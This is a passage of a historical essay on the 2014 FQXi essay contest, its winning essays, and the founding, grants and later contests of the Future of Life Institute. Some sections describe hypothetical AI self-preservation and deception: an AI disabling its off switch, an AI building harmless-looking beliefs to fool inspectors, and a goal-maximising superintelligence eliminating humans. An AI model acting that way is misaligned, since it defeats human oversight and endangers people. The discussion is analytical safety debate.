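In the everyday case of a thermostat and a room, the thermostat (s) responds to the temperature (w) and brings it back towards a set point, whether the room starts too hot or too cold. But if a person keeps changing the set point, that person is doing the steering, and the search for what steers has to go back another step. The same world can contain many such pairs, most of them uninteresting, and the hard part is finding the ones that matter for morality.

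The method is far from usable in practice. Kaas and Rayhawk accepted that it would in principle involve every possible state of the observable universe, which one reader called impractical. Another reader noted that social scientists struggle to isolate the factors behind much simpler human decisions. That reader also asked why the warning should apply only to moral projects, when technology and business could destroy the same processes. The reader's other question was at what point a threat to humanity would justify the risk. Kaas and Rayhawk's warning still holds despite these objections, but it leaves that last question open.

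Hanson and Hossenfelder both thought that people respond to what is near and neglect what is far away, but they disagreed about whether a tool could change that. Their proposals could work together, since her providers would need forecasts and could become readers of his. Kaas and Rayhawk's warning matters most if Hanson is wrong, because a humanity that can barely steer cannot do much of the damage they feared. One with a working system of priority maps could, which is another good reason to try the maps on scientists first.

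### The other prize-winning essays

Eleven more prize-winning essays appear in the book that Aguirre and colleagues edited. Four are mainly about minds and attitudes. Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra called for research to improve the human mind, beginning with mental illness. They put long-term rationality ahead of intelligence because a more intelligent mind that still deceives itself could be dangerous. Dean Rickles, a philosopher of science at Sydney, thought people pass their troubles on to their future selves as if to strangers. He wanted to train them to see that they are creating their own future experiences. He took inspiration from QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which probabilities express an agent's expectations.

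Rick Searle wanted to bring back utopian thinking, both as a standard for judging real societies and in small experimental communities. Most of the communities would fail, but the rest of society could copy what worked. Tejinder Singh, a physicist at the Tata Institute in Mumbai, proposed teaching meditation and attention to the present in schools, universities and workplaces. Singh wanted to reduce worry about the future but did not object to planning for it, so his proposal differs from the present-only thinking that Rickles blamed for many of humanity's problems.

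Other entrants put their hopes in science and education, though Hossenfelder had given up on science lectures. According to the summaries by Aguirre and colleagues, Travis Norsen wants teachers to present science less dogmatically, through its history and controversies, so that scientists can deal better with disputed issues. Mohammed Khalil suggests undergraduate specialisations in energy, more interdisciplinary work, online courses for the public, and Wikipedia-style review articles. Jonathan Dickau argues that play is valuable in learning and in physics research, and that recognising this will lead to more innovation.

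Tommaso Bolognesi considered simulating society on computers so that people could anticipate problems and test solutions before trying them. He was unsure how well this would work. In some cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule, changing a single cell has effects that nobody can predict without running the program. But models with more varied agents can settle into order, and he hoped that data from social networks would make them more accurate. Such a model could be used for Hanson's do-nothing forecast, but the behavior of the automata is a reason to distrust it over long periods.

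The last group of essays looks at ecology and space. Flavio Mercati drew on history to argue that humanity needs a balance with its environment and should preserve biodiversity because settlers will need it to make other planets habitable. Georgina Parry wrote a story about the survivors of overpopulation and climate change, who live in a highly technological world and are thinking of moving to another world. George Gantz asked people to prepare for a first meeting with an alien civilization by drawing on love, respect and humility, which would be useful even if no aliens came.

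### A second civilization on Mars

*The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2014) won no prize, but it circulated as a paper and later appeared in the journal *New Space*. Haqq-Misra agreed with Hossenfelder that humanity already knows how to solve its problems, but thought it lacked the moral insight to act. He argued that such insight comes from experiences that change people's basic preferences in unpredictable ways, and that a new civilization on Mars, free from Earth's control, could provide such an experience.

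He proposed five provisions. Settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth and could not acquire wealth there. Nobody on Earth could trade with Mars or interfere in its development. Scientific work could continue if it did not interfere with that development. Only Martians would decide how to use the land, and whatever settlers brought with them would stay on Mars. If SpaceX landed the first crew, for example, it would lose all control over them and their equipment. If a Chinese crew came next, the two groups would have to settle any dispute over land themselves.

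The plan partly meets Kaas and Rayhawk's concern, because an experiment on another planet would leave most of Earth's moral habits alone. Its weakness is money, since people on Earth could send gifts but no investor could expect a return. Haqq-Misra expected critics to say that ordinary colonies should come first, and answered that Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once they were established. He may be right, but a settlement that cannot pay for its supplies might not last long enough for people on Earth to learn anything from it.

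## What the contest had to do with the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre and colleagues write in the contest book's introduction that the contest's success, and the urgency of the issues it raised, "inspired the foundation of a separate body", FLI. Aguirre helped found both FQXi and FLI, so he was in a position to know. But FLI's founders had agreed to create it by early February 2014, about a month after the contest opened and before the April deadline for entries.

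### The order of events

Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest account by a founder in *Life 3.0*. He made a New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. On a book tour that January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting a nonprofit to improve the future through better management of technology. Aguirre joined them over dinner in Santa Cruz. About a week later, Tallinn agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year after an hour on Skype. The fifth founder was Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student who had started a shared house for young idealists.

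| Date in 2014 | Essay contest | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | FQXi begins taking entries | Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are discussing a nonprofit this month |
| 22 January | | Aguirre joins |
| Late January | | Tallinn promises money |
| Early February | Sandberg forwards the call | Krakovna joins |
| 18 April | Entries close | |
| 23 May | | The founders celebrate FLI's incorporation |
| 30 May | Original deadline for community ratings | |
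| 20 August | Hanson reports a prize | |

Some accounts date FLI's founding to March. FLI's own *Our history* gives May, the month of its launch event at MIT. Krakovna announced the new organisation on the forum LessWrong on 14 June, according to GreaterWrong, another site for reading that forum. Months passed between the first plans and the legal paperwork, so the accounts probably differ on what counts as the founding.

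On any of these dates, FLI came before the prizes. The most charitable reading of the book is that "success" means the 155 entries and the forum discussion, which might have encouraged the founders to incorporate in May. But they already had a team, a name and a promise of money. Tegmark's account of FLI's founding doesn't mention the contest, and FLI doesn't list it in its own history.

Galef (2014) later gave a different version in FLI's *November 2014 Newsletter*, telling subscribers that FLI had run the contest "in partnership with" FQXi. If the contest's success led to FLI's creation, FLI can't have helped to run it from the start. The rules did not name FLI as a partner, and neither did Aguirre and colleagues when they thanked the original four in a preface dated 2015. FLI may have helped in the later stages, or Galef may have counted Tallinn's sponsorship as FLI's, but both are guesses.

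The wording is better evidence of a connection. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge printed FLI's mission statement in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The statement mentions "optimistic visions of the future" and ways for humanity "to steer its own course". The call that Sandberg forwarded used similar language, including the phrase "gloom and doom", and Tegmark recalls that Chita-Tegmark wanted a name for FLI as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible.

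The founders may have borrowed these phrases from the contest, or they may have talked this way already. Either way, the dates fit a common origin with overlapping plans much better than they fit the book's claim. FQXi posed its question before Aguirre joined FLI, and working on it may have helped Tegmark and Aguirre decide what the new institute was for, but the contest's success came too late to influence that decision.

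### The founders' earlier interests

Tegmark's concern predated both projects. From the age of 14, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, he worried that technology was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. His first book was mostly about physics but included a chapter on the subject. FQXi had a narrower purpose when Tegmark launched it at a Templeton Foundation symposium in October 2005. He told Physics Today that it was "run by scientists, for scientists" (*Foundational Questions Institute*, 2005).

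Tallinn had been involved in the field since 2009. He told Edge that a lawsuit over Skype had kept him from much of his usual work at the company, and he used the time to look for other important problems. He read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued that powerful AI would not turn out well without deliberate effort. Tallinn began giving money to organisations that studied existential risk and introducing their members to each other. He also co-founded CSER with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees.

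Tallinn, who studied physics, thought physicists were over-represented among the people he supported because physics teaches a neutral view of the world. Friendship is a simpler explanation for their involvement in FLI, since Tegmark describes both Aguirre and Tallinn as friends he recruited. FQXi may have helped to maintain these ties. Tallinn had spoken at its 2011 conference, and in *Support our work* FQXi says its gatherings led to "the building of new science institutes", though it does not name them. FQXi's network is therefore a more plausible influence on FLI than the essays.

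Dewey is the clearest link between the prize-winners and FLI. He helped prepare a list of AI safety research topics for FLI's first conference and then helped run its first grants programme. His work at FHI would have given FLI good reason to want his help even if he had never entered the contest.

### Tegmark's question about AI

Two weeks after Hanson reported his prize, Tegmark finished *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a short paper that connected the contest's question to physics and AI. He asked how people should try to "shape the future of our Universe" and argued that they need a rigorous answer before they give control to a superintelligent AI.

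Yudkowsky uses "friendly AI" to mean a superintelligence designed to protect humanity and its values. A better understanding of the world, like the extra resources that Dewey mentioned, would help an AI with almost any goal. The AI also has a reason to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. A friendly AI that improved itself should therefore try to remain friendly, which is the basis for hoping that it would.

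Tegmark thought an AI's growing understanding of the world might undermine its goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it learns enough about the brain to conclude that souls do not exist, and its goal no longer means anything. "Maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way.

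An AI might also come to understand its goal and find it pointless. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but they use contraception because they care about their own desires, not the genetic purpose behind them. Tegmark feared that an AI could treat the goal of protecting human values the same way.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They have desires that once served that purpose, and someone who uses contraception is still acting on those desires. The example is better evidence for a different danger, that developers will aim for one goal and produce an AI with a different goal, one that resembles the intended goal only in familiar situations.

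Tegmark also argued that a completely precise goal would have to specify how every particle in the Universe should be arranged at the end of time, but physicists do not know whether time has an end. A score for "goodness" would have to assign a value to each of more than a googolplex possible arrangements, most of which contain no stars, planets or people.

Some physical quantities are easier to define, but maximizing them would be a poor idea:

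- Maximizing entropy, a measure of disorder, would lead in the absence of gravity to a uniform Universe where nothing changes.
- Maximizing the amount of consciousness could favour 10 billion people in unbearable pain over 9 billion happy ones.
- Maximizing computing capacity would give an AI no reason to keep humans if it could use their atoms more efficiently.

Tegmark argued that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a superintelligent AI with an exact physical goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them. The same would be true if someone gave a machine Dewey's Aim for Large as its goal. Dewey meant the rule for people, who would still be there to decide what to do with a large future.

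Tegmark probably asked for more precision than people need. A doctor can improve a patient's health without defining health in terms of particles, and an AI that let people correct it would not need a perfect goal at the start. Such an AI is also hard to build. Tallinn told Edge that an advanced system that discovered its off switch would have reasons to disable the switch, and he called for research on "corrigibility", the design of systems that accept correction.

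### The first AI safety grants

FLI spent much of 2014 preparing a conference for AI researchers, which it held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tegmark wanted the researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could begin at once. He writes that Elon Musk nearly withdrew his support on 27 December because Musk feared a safety programme might give reckless developers a false sense of security. After a long call, Musk offered $5 million and then suggested $10 million.

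FLI used part of the money for an open competition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for $105 million, and FLI awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams. The awards totaled about 180 times the amount FQXi had offered for the prizes it awarded in the essay contest. Musk's donation supplied $6 million, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the strongest proposals.

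FQXi does not seem to have had a formal role in the Future of Life Institute's grants program. In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI took responsibility for administration and expert review. It sent the money through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which the charity makes grants on a donor's advice. At the time, FQXi was running its own call for research on the physics of "what happens" (*FQXi's Focus on "Events"* (2015)).

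The two programmes still had much in common. FQXi also makes grants through a donor-advised fund at the same foundation, according to InfluenceWatch's *Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi)*. A later FQXi programme on consciousness, described in the Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Consciousness in the Physical World*, required applicants to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV with up to five earlier publications. FLI had asked for nearly the same things in 2015. Tegmark and Aguirre had years of experience with FQXi's grants by then and probably carried the procedure over.

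They also carried over the idea of paying for work that ordinary funders avoid. FLI expected to spend roughly half of the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. Although computer science was to get the largest share, Tegmark did not think the problem was only technical. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) agreed with Tallinn that many of humanity's troubles come from incentives that leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. De Neufville had made much the same argument in the contest.

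Open Philanthropy found the results of the grants hard to judge. After a year and a half, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grant recipients and 87 workshops they had organised or joined. Dewey, who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and that nine others looked promising. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

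### Later contests

FLI has since held its own contests, most of which have given entrants much less freedom than FQXi did in 2014. An exception is the 2020 "Better Futures" contest, which FLI co-hosted. It invited short stories about relations between species and encouraged writers to imagine desirable futures and how people might reach them. It required fiction, but its aim was otherwise close to that of the 2014 contest.

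In 2022 FLI offered $100,000 in a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to write a detailed and plausible history of a future in which people had solved AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, before 2045. FLI wanted hopeful futures that people could discuss and work towards, but entrants had to assume a solution to the problem that had troubled Tegmark in 2014.

One finalist's entry described a way to read an advanced AI's beliefs and ask it, for example, whether anything like humans would still be walking around in 100 years if people gave it free access to the internet. If the answer was disturbing, governments would learn of the danger in time. The finalist later conceded that the AI might build a harmless-looking set of beliefs to fool its inspectors. So entrants could still think about what the set premise left out, although they had to do so within a success story.

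"Superintelligence Imagined" (2024) was more direct, asking for creative work that would explain the risks of superintelligence to the public. FLI based another contest on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in which Aguirre argues that people should build controllable tools rather than AI that surpasses them in general, and asked entrants to bring the essay's ideas to a wider audience. Hanson won a commendation in 2014 for doubting that humanity can steer much at all, but it is hard to see what a sceptic like him could enter in that contest.

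The 2014 contest wasn't neutral either, because FQXi wanted more hopeful visions of the future, but it let entrants decide what the main dangers were and what to do about them. FLI's narrower contests make sense for an organisation that wants to spread a conclusion it has already reached, but they are less useful for finding out whether that conclusion is right.

FQXi returned to science with its 2025 contest, "How Quantum is Life?", which was about quantum physics and living things. Judges were due to assess the finalists between 2 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. To reach the final, authors had to rate three essays that FQXi assigned to them, which gave them less opportunity to pick out a close rival and mark it down.

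### FLI in 2026

FLI began with volunteers and now has more than 35 full-time staff. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though "oldest" is doubtful because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received one of FLI's 2015 grants, was founded earlier.

Much of FLI's work is now campaigning. In March 2023 it called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In its "Pro-Human AI Declaration" of March 2026, FLI demanded that humans stay in charge of AI and that companies answer for the harm they cause. More than a million people had signed the declaration by September. On 1 October FLI reported that it had held a "Pro-Human Assembly"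 in Washington.

The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair. Tallinn, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna are on the board with them, so the five people who planned FLI while the essay contest was open still govern it.
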